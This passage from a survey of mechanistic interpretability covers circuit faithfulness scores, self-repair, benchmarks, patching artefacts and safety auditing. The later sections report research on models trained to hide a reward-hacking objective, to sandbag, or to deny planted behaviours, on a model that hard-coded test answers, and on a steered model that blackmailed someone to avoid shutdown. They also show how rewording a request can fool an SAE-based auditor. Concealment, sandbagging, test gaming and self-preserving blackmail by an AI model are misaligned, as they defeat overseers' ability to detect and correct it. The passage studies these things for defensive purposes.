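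A circuit's score even depends on whether you average across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 5 and 0.2, and the circuit's are 4 and 0.6. Dividing the averages gives 2.3/2.6, or 88 percent. Averaging the separate ratios, 80 and 300 percent, gives 190 percent. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages, which is more stable because prompts with tiny differences can't dominate it. Per-prompt scores, however, show whether the circuit works on individual sentences. For the indirect-object circuit they varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so part of the good average came from errors that cancelled out.

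Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other published circuits. They also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They think Wang and colleagues would have been much less confident if the scores had been far from 100 percent, and might have included different connections.

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports one circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48, meaning that its logit difference was about three and a half times the full model's, and another with a faithfulness of 0.07. The scores moved slowly towards 1 as the researchers added more features to the circuits. Faithfulness is a ratio, so it makes sense to read it as the share of the behaviour explained only when it lies between 0 and 1, and even then not always.

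### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. They discovered that other heads, the backup name movers, had taken over the copying. Because of this self-repair, ablating a part can make it look much less important than it is.

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout was the cause, because this training technique randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer led another to compensate even in models trained without dropout, and that late MLPs lower the probability of whichever token is currently most likely. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured self-repair on ordinary text in models of several sizes and families, and found imperfect self-repair for many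 heads in the later layers.

The word "repair" suggests that something switches on when a part fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a simpler mechanism. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the preference for the right verdict. Instead of just deleting their signal, the researchers turned it down gradually and measured how much later parts contributed to the verdict:

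$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is removed and −1 when it is reversed. A part with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, which always works against the signal. If $\mathrm{own}_r$ is −0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −1.5, the part contributes −2 normally and −0.5 once the signal is removed. This change restores 1.5 to the verdict, although no new part has become active.

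Of the 81 later directions that the signal could reach, 68 responded measurably in this way, and 52 of those acted as counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the results at intermediate values fairly well. The researchers had chosen directions whose outputs concern truth or falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other parts of the model. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, all as counterweights.

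Zero and average ablation correspond to values of $\lambda$ that depend on the prompt, so they may remove only part of a signal or reverse it. This is another reason different ablation methods give different results.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, goes further than ordinary ablation by testing whether each part carries the information that the explanation assigns to it. As *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes it, the procedure intervenes on every connection in the network. It gives connections outside the circuit activations from random inputs, and gives those inside it activations from random inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. If performance falls sharply, the explanation has left out something that matters.

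Wang and colleagues tested whether the S-inhibition heads transmit only the position of the repeated name. They replaced the heads' output with the output the same heads produce on a sentence with different names in the same positions. If the heads transmitted only position, this should not have changed the logit difference. It fell from 3.55 to 2.45, so the heads also transmit something about which name it is. Reversing only the position signal had a larger effect, reducing the difference to −0.99.

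Few explanations of language models have gone through the full causal scrubbing procedure. It has to treat every path from input to output separately, and Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Gao and colleagues report that their circuits do not fully pass, although they come from models trained to be easy to interpret. One of the procedure's two conditions alone was much harder to satisfy than the test with averages. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three formal methods. The strictest, full causal abstraction, requires the explanation and the network to agree under every corresponding intervention.

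### Comparing methods on a common benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, standardizes many of these choices so that researchers can compare methods. It covers GPT-2 small and three newer models with up to 8 billion parameters. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's two parts and the results of an open competition.

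One part of the benchmark tests methods for locating circuits. Each method produces circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1 to 50 percent of the model's components, and the benchmark calculates $f$ for each size. It then combines these values into two scores. The performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of $f$ against circuit size, so higher is better. The model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so lower is better.

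The performance ratio and the distance from the model's performance can rate the same change differently. Removing the negative name movers from Wang and colleagues' circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, or from 87 to 114 percent of the model's. This is an improvement by the ratio but slightly worse by distance, and the circuit now leaves out two heads that the model uses. Distance is therefore the better measure of an explanation.

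These are the distances on the indirect-object task:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, averages | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Attribution patching, resampling | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Best competition entry | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

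Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the separate effects of patching each connection, all at once, and integrated gradients make the estimates more accurate. The benchmark tests circuits with resampling, which helps explain why methods based on resampling do better on it. On GPT-2 small, using resampling made a tenfold difference.

The competition entry in the last row repeated the scoring on different samples of the training data and dropped connections that helped in some samples and hurt in others. It was less reliable elsewhere, scoring 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama, against 0.09 for plain attribution patching with resampling. Another entry, which combined several scoring methods, did best on the performance ratio.

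The two measures still disagreed in late 2026. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduced a method that learns which parts matter instead of estimating it from gradients. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared it with a newer method that looks for interactions between parts, including the kind of backup that hides a part's importance. Matryoshka attribution had the higher performance ratio, but mostly because its circuits overshot the model's performance. The average distance over 12 combinations of model and task was about 0.92 for Matryoshka attribution and 0.24 for the interaction method. These circuits consist of whole heads and MLPs, so the figures aren't comparable with those in the table.

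### Locating a variable

The other part of the benchmark asks where a model stores a particular variable, such as the continent a city is in. A method proposes a part of the activation, and the test copies that part from a prompt about another city. The score is the share of cases in which the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. For Llama, averaged over layers, the scores in percent were:

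| What the test swaps | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| Selected SAE features | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| Selected dimensions of the activation | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| Directions found by DAS | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| DAS with a nonlinear step | 84 | 70 | 72 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns from examples of the desired output changes which directions produce them. SAE features did worse at this task than the activation's own dimensions. In November 2026, *Programmable Semantic Interventions* still used DAS as its main comparison.

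The nonlinear step added 9 to 12 points, but Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method can find variables the model doesn't contain. DAS already raises this problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) re-examined an older benchmark in which DAS typically had two to three times the effect of swapping the entire activation. The entire activation includes whatever DAS swaps, so a larger effect doesn't mean DAS has found more of the variable. After subtracting the score on a control task with arbitrary labels, DAS typically beat the full swap in only the two smallest of nine models.

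Accuracy can also be high when a method has found nothing. If the variable stays the same in 80 percent of the test pairs, a method that never changes anything scores 80 percent. *PLOT* (2026) therefore reports accuracy separately for pairs in which the variable changes and pairs in which it doesn't.

### Which features change behaviour

Researchers who examine a model for signs of trouble often start with features whose labels look relevant. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that features with nearly identical descriptions can have different effects. When a model answered a question about the colour of grass, two features for "green" were active in similar layers. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature connected mainly to later features for the numerical colour codes that programmers use. When the researchers asked for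 the code for green, suppressing this feature made the model give the code for blue.

They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random ranking would give 0.5. Given the texts that most activate each feature, Opus scored 0.457, hardly better than chance. When it was also given the tokens each feature directly promotes, it scored 0.446. With each feature's strongest connections to later features added as well, it scored 0.355. In a group of five, that score would put the right feature between second and third place on average.

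The same method picked out one of several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5. In one test scenario, the model faces shutdown and could blackmail the person responsible, but it normally refuses to. Strengthening this feature made it blackmail the person, while strengthening the others did not. Ten groups is a small sample, and Anthropic calls the work preliminary. Still, the result is a good reason to intervene on the model in question before relying on a feature's label in a safety assessment.

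### What a good score supports

Wang and colleagues' 87 percent figure applies to 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, working with all the MLPs, tested on sentences from 15 templates while the other heads were held at their average activations over three-name sentences. It is good evidence that these heads can do most of the task under those conditions. It doesn't establish that the model uses nothing else, or that no other circuit would pass the same test. Khan and colleagues point out that benchmarks such as MIB score how well a method locates a circuit, not whether anyone has explained the circuit correctly.

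*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) lists three requirements for causal claims about single heads. Researchers must check that their code removes what they intend. They must also use a continuous measure that isn't already at its limit, and compare the head with similar heads on data that wasn't used to choose it. A null result must meet the same requirements, and even then self-repair, in which other parts of the model compensate for the removed head, can hide an effect.

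A successful prediction about new inputs can support the description of a mechanism as well as its location. Since the indirect-object circuit works by detecting a repeated name, Wang and colleagues expected the model to struggle when both names were repeated. They added sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, the model did so only 0.4 percent of the time. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. They also don't fully understand how the model processes sentences in which both names are repeated. In those sentences the S-inhibition heads attend to both names, a pattern that never arose in the sentences used to find the circuit.

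## Looking for rival explanations, artefacts and failures on new inputs

Two explanations of the same network can contradict each other and both get perfect scores. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations and test each one.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, such as "p or q, but not both" and "p without q, or q without p". A mechanistic explanation has to specify which gates the network uses and which neurons act as those gates.

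One strategy is to find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to match each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate whose output always agreed with the neuron's activation. They found about 536 ways per circuit on average, or 45,543 explanations in total.

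The opposite strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps when researchers swap activations between inputs. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on the XOR network, and both matched perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. The researchers also trained a much larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

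These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because they treat two circuits as different even if they differ by one connection. The first strategy also tests only whether a circuit gives the right outputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, uses a simple example to show how a stricter test can help. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two nodes called A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A gives the right output for both inputs, and so does a circuit containing only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help to choose between them, because they are the same size.

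Intervening on A and B shows which circuit is correct. If researchers set A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit containing both. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would also rule out the two smaller circuits. The interventions to try are obvious in this example, but in a large model, redundant pathways may be active only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish them.

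### Many circuits for one behaviour

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for rival circuits in GPT-2, mostly for the task of naming the indirect object. Their search learns which of the model's roughly 32,500 connections to keep and sets the rest to zero. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing that circuit's connections.

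The first circuit had 1,158 connections and the second had 1,289, but they shared only 96. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, so the overlap is very small but about twice what chance would produce. Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. Each circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in every test sentence. When the researchers removed either circuit and kept everything else, the model was right only about 46 percent of the time.

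They then ran the search 20 times. The circuits had 929 connections on average, but only 11 connections appeared in all of them. Without the penalty, 20 connections appeared in all of them, so different random starting points were enough to produce most of the variety. Other search methods were also unstable. Circuits from one version of attribution patching changed when the researchers changed only the names in the sentences. Circuits from ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, depended on the arbitrary order in which it went through the heads of a layer.

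It is less clear that GPT-2 really has so many mechanisms for this task. Chen and colleagues think that all these circuits are active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which matter mainly after an ablation. But a search over thousands of connections can assemble a circuit that the model doesn't use, as Drori showed with a nonsense task. The circuits also only had to rank the right name higher, which is much easier than reproducing the model's logits.

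One of their own comparisons suggests that rival circuits differ partly because the target is easy. The two least similar circuits found by Edge Pruning shared 6 percent of their combined connections when circuits only had to get the task right, and 34 percent when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The circuits differed less under the stricter target, but 34 percent is still far from agreement.

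The smallest circuit they found has three connections, which run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to one late attention head, and from that head to the output. This circuit gets 86.7 percent of the sentences right. The connection into the head supplies only its values, so nothing in the circuit determines where the head attends. Wang and colleagues describe the same head as a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of names it attends to. The circuit may therefore work by lowering the logit of the name that occurs twice by more than it lowers the logit of the name that occurs once. If so, it is a shortcut that gives the right answer without the steps Wang and colleagues described.

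When Chen and colleagues barred the search from using any of these three connections, it found no circuit more than 80 percent accurate on the whole task, though it found accurate circuits for each of the two orders of names separately. Some connections therefore seem harder to replace than the low overlap suggests.

Chen and colleagues still regard each circuit as a set of parts that affect the behaviour, but as one of many such sets rather than the only mechanism.

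### When two explanations are the same

One reply to these results is that several descriptions can be true at different levels of detail, just as "this program sorts a list" and a line-by-line account of the program can both be true. The reply works well for the networks that add by the clock and pizza methods, if both methods are versions of one more abstract algorithm. It works less well for the XOR network. Méloux and colleagues accept that explanations at different levels can coexist, which is why they compared only explanations of the same behaviour at the same level. Their two algorithms use different intermediate steps, so at that level they can't both be how the network computes XOR, unless it computes XOR twice.

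Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps people predict or control the model. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions. Rival circuits, however, may agree only on the inputs that researchers tested. Two circuits that produce the right name in a set of template sentences could give different answers on unusual ones, and then it matters which circuit the model uses.

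To apply the first reply, researchers need a way to decide whether two explanations are the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Their test of this compares two models without requiring a description of what either one does. They first make variants of each model by changing parts outside its circuit, which should not change its algorithm. Then they check whether the model's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. The score is 0 if its own variants are always closer, and close to 1 if each is closer about equally often.

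Sun and Toneva tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether ten numbers include each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms and made 100 transformers for each. Four algorithms sort the list and then check it, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. Pairs of models with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting model and a counting model averaged 0.01. The score therefore depends to some extent on level of detail, since two ways of sorting are the same in outline but differ in their steps.

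They also compared GPT-2 with Pythia, a family of open models made for research, on the indirect-object task. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for it. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them, though there were exceptions, including a Pythia model that was unexpectedly similar to one of the GPT-2 models. If a small Pythia model does the task the same way as a large one, researchers could study the small one and apply the result to both. But the method needs a circuit before it can produce variants, so its results are also subject to the uncertainty about which circuit is the right one.

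### What a random network would score

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain areas whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many small areas without correcting for the number of tests, so some of them matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should run their whole analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism they are looking for, such as one with random weights. If the analysis still returns an explanation, a similar result on the real model is weak evidence for the mechanism.

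Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do badly when checked against models with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. They then had a language model label 100 features from each SAE and tested how well each label picked out the tokens that activate the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions were about the same. The SAEs' reconstructions were often similarly accurate too.

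Features from random models mostly responded to one token or a few, while those from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if the model builds up more abstract concepts. A random network still gives different tokens different activations, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to the word "the". The labels for random networks may therefore have been accurate, but they described something already present in the text. A high average label score doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

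The result also depends on model size. Random weights lowered the label scores in the smallest Pythia model, and Bricken and colleagues had seen a clear difference between trained and random weights in a one-layer transformer. A check that separates the two in a small model may therefore fail to do so in a larger one.

Random networks can also serve as the baseline for a statistical test. Suppose that $T$ is the score of an explanation on the real model, such as a probe's accuracy, and that researchers repeat the analysis on $B$ random networks to get scores $T_1, \ldots, T_B$. The p-value is

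$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of } T_b \text{ that are at least } T}{B + 1}$$

If none of 100 random networks does as well as the real model, $p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty such networks would be enough to bring $p$ below the usual threshold of 0.05.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three kinds of probe. Probes for whether a film review is favourable did much better than chance in every layer of BERT, but they were not significantly better than probes on randomised copies of BERT in any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. The third kind predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model. For this comparison, the researchers kept the trained token embeddings and randomised only the later weights. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which fell to 0.38 after all the random layers. The trained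 layers did a little better than the random ones, and the difference was significant by the end of the model.

BERT may still contain information about sentiment despite these results. Individual words such as "awful" reveal a good deal about sentiment, and their codes remain distinguishable after passing through random layers. The random network shows how much a probe can read when the model has computed nothing useful, so only the improvement over it is evidence of learned computation.

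Researchers can also randomise a single layer to see whether it matters, or use a partly trained model to see when a representation appeared. Eftekharizadeh used scrambled labels as a control, and they reproduced most of the effect of a promising direction. An explanation that passes such tests isn't necessarily unique. The two-node network, for example, computes its output by real mechanisms but has several faithful circuits.

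### Illusions from patching

Intervention tests can also produce artefacts. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues described an illusion that can occur when researchers patch one direction in an activation instead of the whole activation. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Parasite Features* that the illusion involves one direction that distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output, and another that would affect the output but normally stays inactive.

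For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 or −1 depending on the input, but it has no effect on later parts of the model. The second would change the model's answer if it were nonzero, but it is 0 on every input. Researchers then patch along the diagonal direction (1, 1), from an input with activation (1, 0) into one with (−1, 0). The two activations differ by (2, 0), and the diagonal part of that difference is (1, 1). Adding it to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The second coordinate is now nonzero, so the answer changes, and the model appears to use the first coordinate.

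Wu and colleagues replied that a direction the model uses may overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so an intervention isn't unfaithful just because it involves some ignored directions. Méloux and colleagues report that they also argued that an explanation based on such an intervention still lets researchers predict and manipulate the model. This second argument is a good defence of the method as a way to control a model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the model does when nobody intervenes.

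Sutter and colleagues describe a more general version of the problem, in which both directions can be active in normal use. They tested a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a feature in a Pythia model that would link the subject's gender to the verb's form.

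Researchers using distributed alignment search (DAS) found a feature for the subject's gender that had a strong effect on the verb. The model has one direction that distinguishes masculine from feminine subjects and another that makes plural verbs more likely. DAS had combined these directions into one feature, so copying it from a sentence about a woman into one about a man pushed the model towards "are". The researchers call this a parasite feature.

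Ordinary DAS had a weaker effect because it can only rotate the activations. Suppose the gender coordinate is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the number coordinate is −1 in both sentences and has to rise above 0 for a plural verb. The genders differ by 2, and patching along a rotated direction can raise the number coordinate by at most half of that, so it only reaches 0. The researchers also allowed DAS to stretch and skew two dimensions after the rotation, which removes this limit. They proved that an adjustable linear map of this general kind can always create a parasite feature if the model has both directions and the inputs form tight enough groups. Under stricter conditions, rotation alone is enough to create one.

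The gender rule example does no harm because nobody would seriously propose that rule. A second example is more worrying because the feature was plausible. In 27 + 64, the last digits add up to more than 9, so a model that adds the way people do at school has to carry a 1. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes this carried 1 as a variable to look for. Using the more flexible map, Sutter and colleagues found a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to represent it. Replacing that feature's value with the value from a sum without a carry made the model answer 81 instead of 91.

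They then removed the two dimensions containing this feature. If the model used these dimensions to carry the 1, it should have made many more mistakes, but its accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing two random dimensions left accuracy at 99.1 percent on average. The result isn't conclusive, because self-repair might have hidden some of the damage. The model may also represent the carried 1 in a way that no linear method can find.

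The researchers found a second reason for doubt when they moved the activations to many points in the plane of the two dimensions and recorded how the answer changed. With a real feature, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, normal inputs already lie in the region that matches their answer. With the parasite features, both groups of inputs lay in the middle, where the intervention changes nothing, and the regions that changed the answer lay to either side, in a different direction. Other researchers could use this check on features that pass an ordinary patching test.

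### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

Researchers are even more likely to find something that isn't there if their map can bend the activations as well as rotate and stretch them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that researchers who may use any reversible map can match any network that solves a task with any algorithm that solves it. Under such a match, swapping an intermediate value between two inputs always changes the network's output as the algorithm predicts.

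The proof assumes that there are countably many possible inputs, that every layer gives each input a different activation, and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that produces it. The network must also have enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order. Language models seem to meet these conditions at least approximately. Since every input has its own activation, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input and assign it whatever intermediate value the algorithm requires. After the swap, the map can produce an activation that gives the required output, so the map performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

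Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. They used an algorithm for the indirect-object task that first works out the order of the names and then picks one. An eight-layer nonlinear map gave a 100 percent match in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. A linear map came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and its score improved at about the same time as the model learned the task.

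The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, not that researchers can learn it from limited examples or that it will work on new ones. One of the algorithms they tested on a different task never scored much above 50 percent, even with a nonlinear map. But the maps for random language models worked on test sentences held out of training, so testing on new examples of the same kind doesn't always expose the problem.

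Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss anything the model represents nonlinearly, and there is good evidence that such representations exist. But with more complicated maps, a high score is weaker evidence about the model. This applies to the higher scores that DAS got with a nonlinear step on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Running the same method on a random network would give some indication of how much of the gain came from the model.

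### Rewording the input

An explanation may also fail when someone says the same thing in different words. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested this for SAEs and transcoders on five small open models. They listed the 20 most active features before and after changing a sentence, then divided the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one. This overlap is 1 if the lists are identical and 10/30, or 0.33, if they share 10 features.

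The smallest change replaced one word with a synonym from WordNet, a database of English words. The largest had a language model rephrase the whole sentence. The researchers looked for changes that reduced the overlap as much as possible, so the figures show how bad it can get and not what happens on average. These are the results for the worst layer of each model:

| Model | SAE, one synonym | SAE, rephrased | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, rephrased |
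|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.37 | 0.12 | not tested | not tested |

An overlap of 0.27 means only eight or nine of the 20 features stayed on the list after one word changed. That was the worst result, and the other SAEs and transcoders kept between about 11 and 16. But another search might find changes that reduce the overlap further, so these figures are all upper limits on the worst-case overlap.

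Ladner and Althoff illustrate the risk with a request about cultivating a pathogen. With the original wording, the most active features concern pathogens. After a small change, they concern workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

The features may have changed because the model itself processed the sentences differently. A WordNet synonym can fit a different sense of a word, and models can be sensitive even to harmless changes. Swapping one synonym changed the model's next-token prediction in 21 percent of cases. An accurate SAE should reflect such changes in the model, so low overlap doesn't necessarily mean the SAE is flawed. High overlap doesn't show that an SAE is good either, because a useless one that reported the same 20 features for every sentence would score 1.

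Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured how far the SAE's reconstruction could be from the model's real activation. They used a verifier, a program that can prove limits on a network's output for a whole region of inputs. The region contains the activations for the different wordings and everything between them, and the verifier proves an upper limit on the error in any one coordinate. In GPT-2 these limits were looser in later layers. The errors that the researchers found by searching were larger there too, so the limits weren't looser only because the verifier overestimated the error.

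They then trained the SAE for GPT-2's layer 6 further, with a penalty on the largest error that the verifier couldn't rule out. This cut the proven limit by about 90 percent and the average number of active features by 81 percent, to about 14. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that no change of wording in the region would remove them from the list. The true number may be higher, because a proof has to allow for the worst case, as it did for the compact proofs of small networks. Ladner and Althoff think the model's own sensitivity to wording is a likely reason for the low figure.

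The guarantees apply to one layer at a time. To extend them to the whole model, the researchers would have to show that every activation leaving one layer falls inside the region checked for the next. For layer 6 of GPT-2, the checked region is still about five times too small. Even a perfect guarantee about the error wouldn't ensure that the SAE has a separate feature for every dangerous concept an auditor might want to find.

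## What interpretability has contributed to safety assessments

Developers assess a model's safety mainly by testing how it behaves. Interpretability methods add to this if they reveal a problem the tests miss or explain one the tests found. It is hard to tell whether they do either on an ordinary model, because nobody knows all the problems it has. Researchers have therefore tried the methods on models with a deliberately planted problem.

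### Searching for planted behaviour

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and teams that don't know what it is try to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), the flaw was a reward-hacking objective. Reward hacking means getting high scores in training without doing what the developers wanted. The researchers had also trained the model to conceal this objective, but three of the four teams found it.

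This result doesn't show how much the successful teams gained from looking inside the model. Two techniques from the same study need no access to activations. In one, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. In the other, the model continues plain text without the usual chat format. Both may draw out information that the model withholds when it responds as the assistant.

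In *Auditing games for sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors tried to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Black-box access, which let them prompt a model but not see its activations, wasn't enough. They also tried methods that use the model's internals or train it further, but still couldn't reliably tell these models from normal ones.

Auditing games with human players are hard to repeat because a person who knows the answer can't play again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead used an AI agent as the auditor and gave it 56 models to investigate, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each model had one of 14 behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety.

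Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had behaved this way. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess. They trained half of them using only examples of good concealment, and the rest using a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool. These are some of the success rates:

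| Additional tool | Uses activations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's reply, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

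The helper model wrote many different prompts for a technique, ran them all and gave the agent the results. Without the helper model, the agent often didn't use the technique at all, or used it badly.

The five internal tools were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. With the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models trained on documents, but changed it by only about one percentage point on models trained on conversations. With the stronger training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 points on the document-trained models and 3.8 points on the conversation-trained models.

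Across all 56 models, these gains and losses roughly cancel out. But the average includes honesty steering, which did 13 points worse than chat alone, so the other four internal tools must have averaged about 38 or 39 percent, slightly better than chat alone. With only 14 behaviours, a difference this small could easily depend on which behaviours the researchers chose.

### When looking inside helped the auditor

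SAEs clearly helped the agent audit one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user asked about specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With SAEs it succeeded in 8, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. With activation oracles it succeeded in 14. But two of the techniques that use only prompts succeeded in 15 runs each, so the agent didn't need access to the model's internals to find this behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues had also used this model while developing their tools, so the tools may work better on it than on other models.

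None of the internal tools helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another when it used the helper and had the model write the user's messages. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. The SAEs, logit lens and oracles had examined activations from 50 general prompts. If none of those prompts mentioned Anthropic, the activations may have contained little sign of the behaviour.

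Sometimes the agent failed to use relevant internal evidence. When one model couldn't solve a programming problem, it wrote code that gave the expected answers to the test cases and presented this as a complete solution. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and didn't check for this kind of cheating. Honesty steering misled the agent, because the steered models often claimed to have faults they didn't have and the agent spent its time investigating them.

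Some of these failures may reflect the limits of Haiku 4.5 more than those of the tools. A more capable agent might make better use of the same features, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap could narrow as agents improve. On the other hand, the planted behaviours may be unusually easy to detect from a model's internals. In *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces in activation differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared a model's activations before and after training on a narrow subject. An agent given this information identified the subject significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. Developers have the advantage of being able to make this comparison, because they have both versions of the model. But a problem that develops gradually over a long and varied training run may not leave such a clear trace.

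### SAE features against simple probes

An auditor looking for an unknown flaw doesn't know what to test for. Detecting a known kind of problem is easier, because researchers can collect examples of it and train a classifier. A chatbot's developer might, for instance, want to flag requests from users who intend harm. A linear probe calculates the probability of harmful intent from the model's activation vector $h$:

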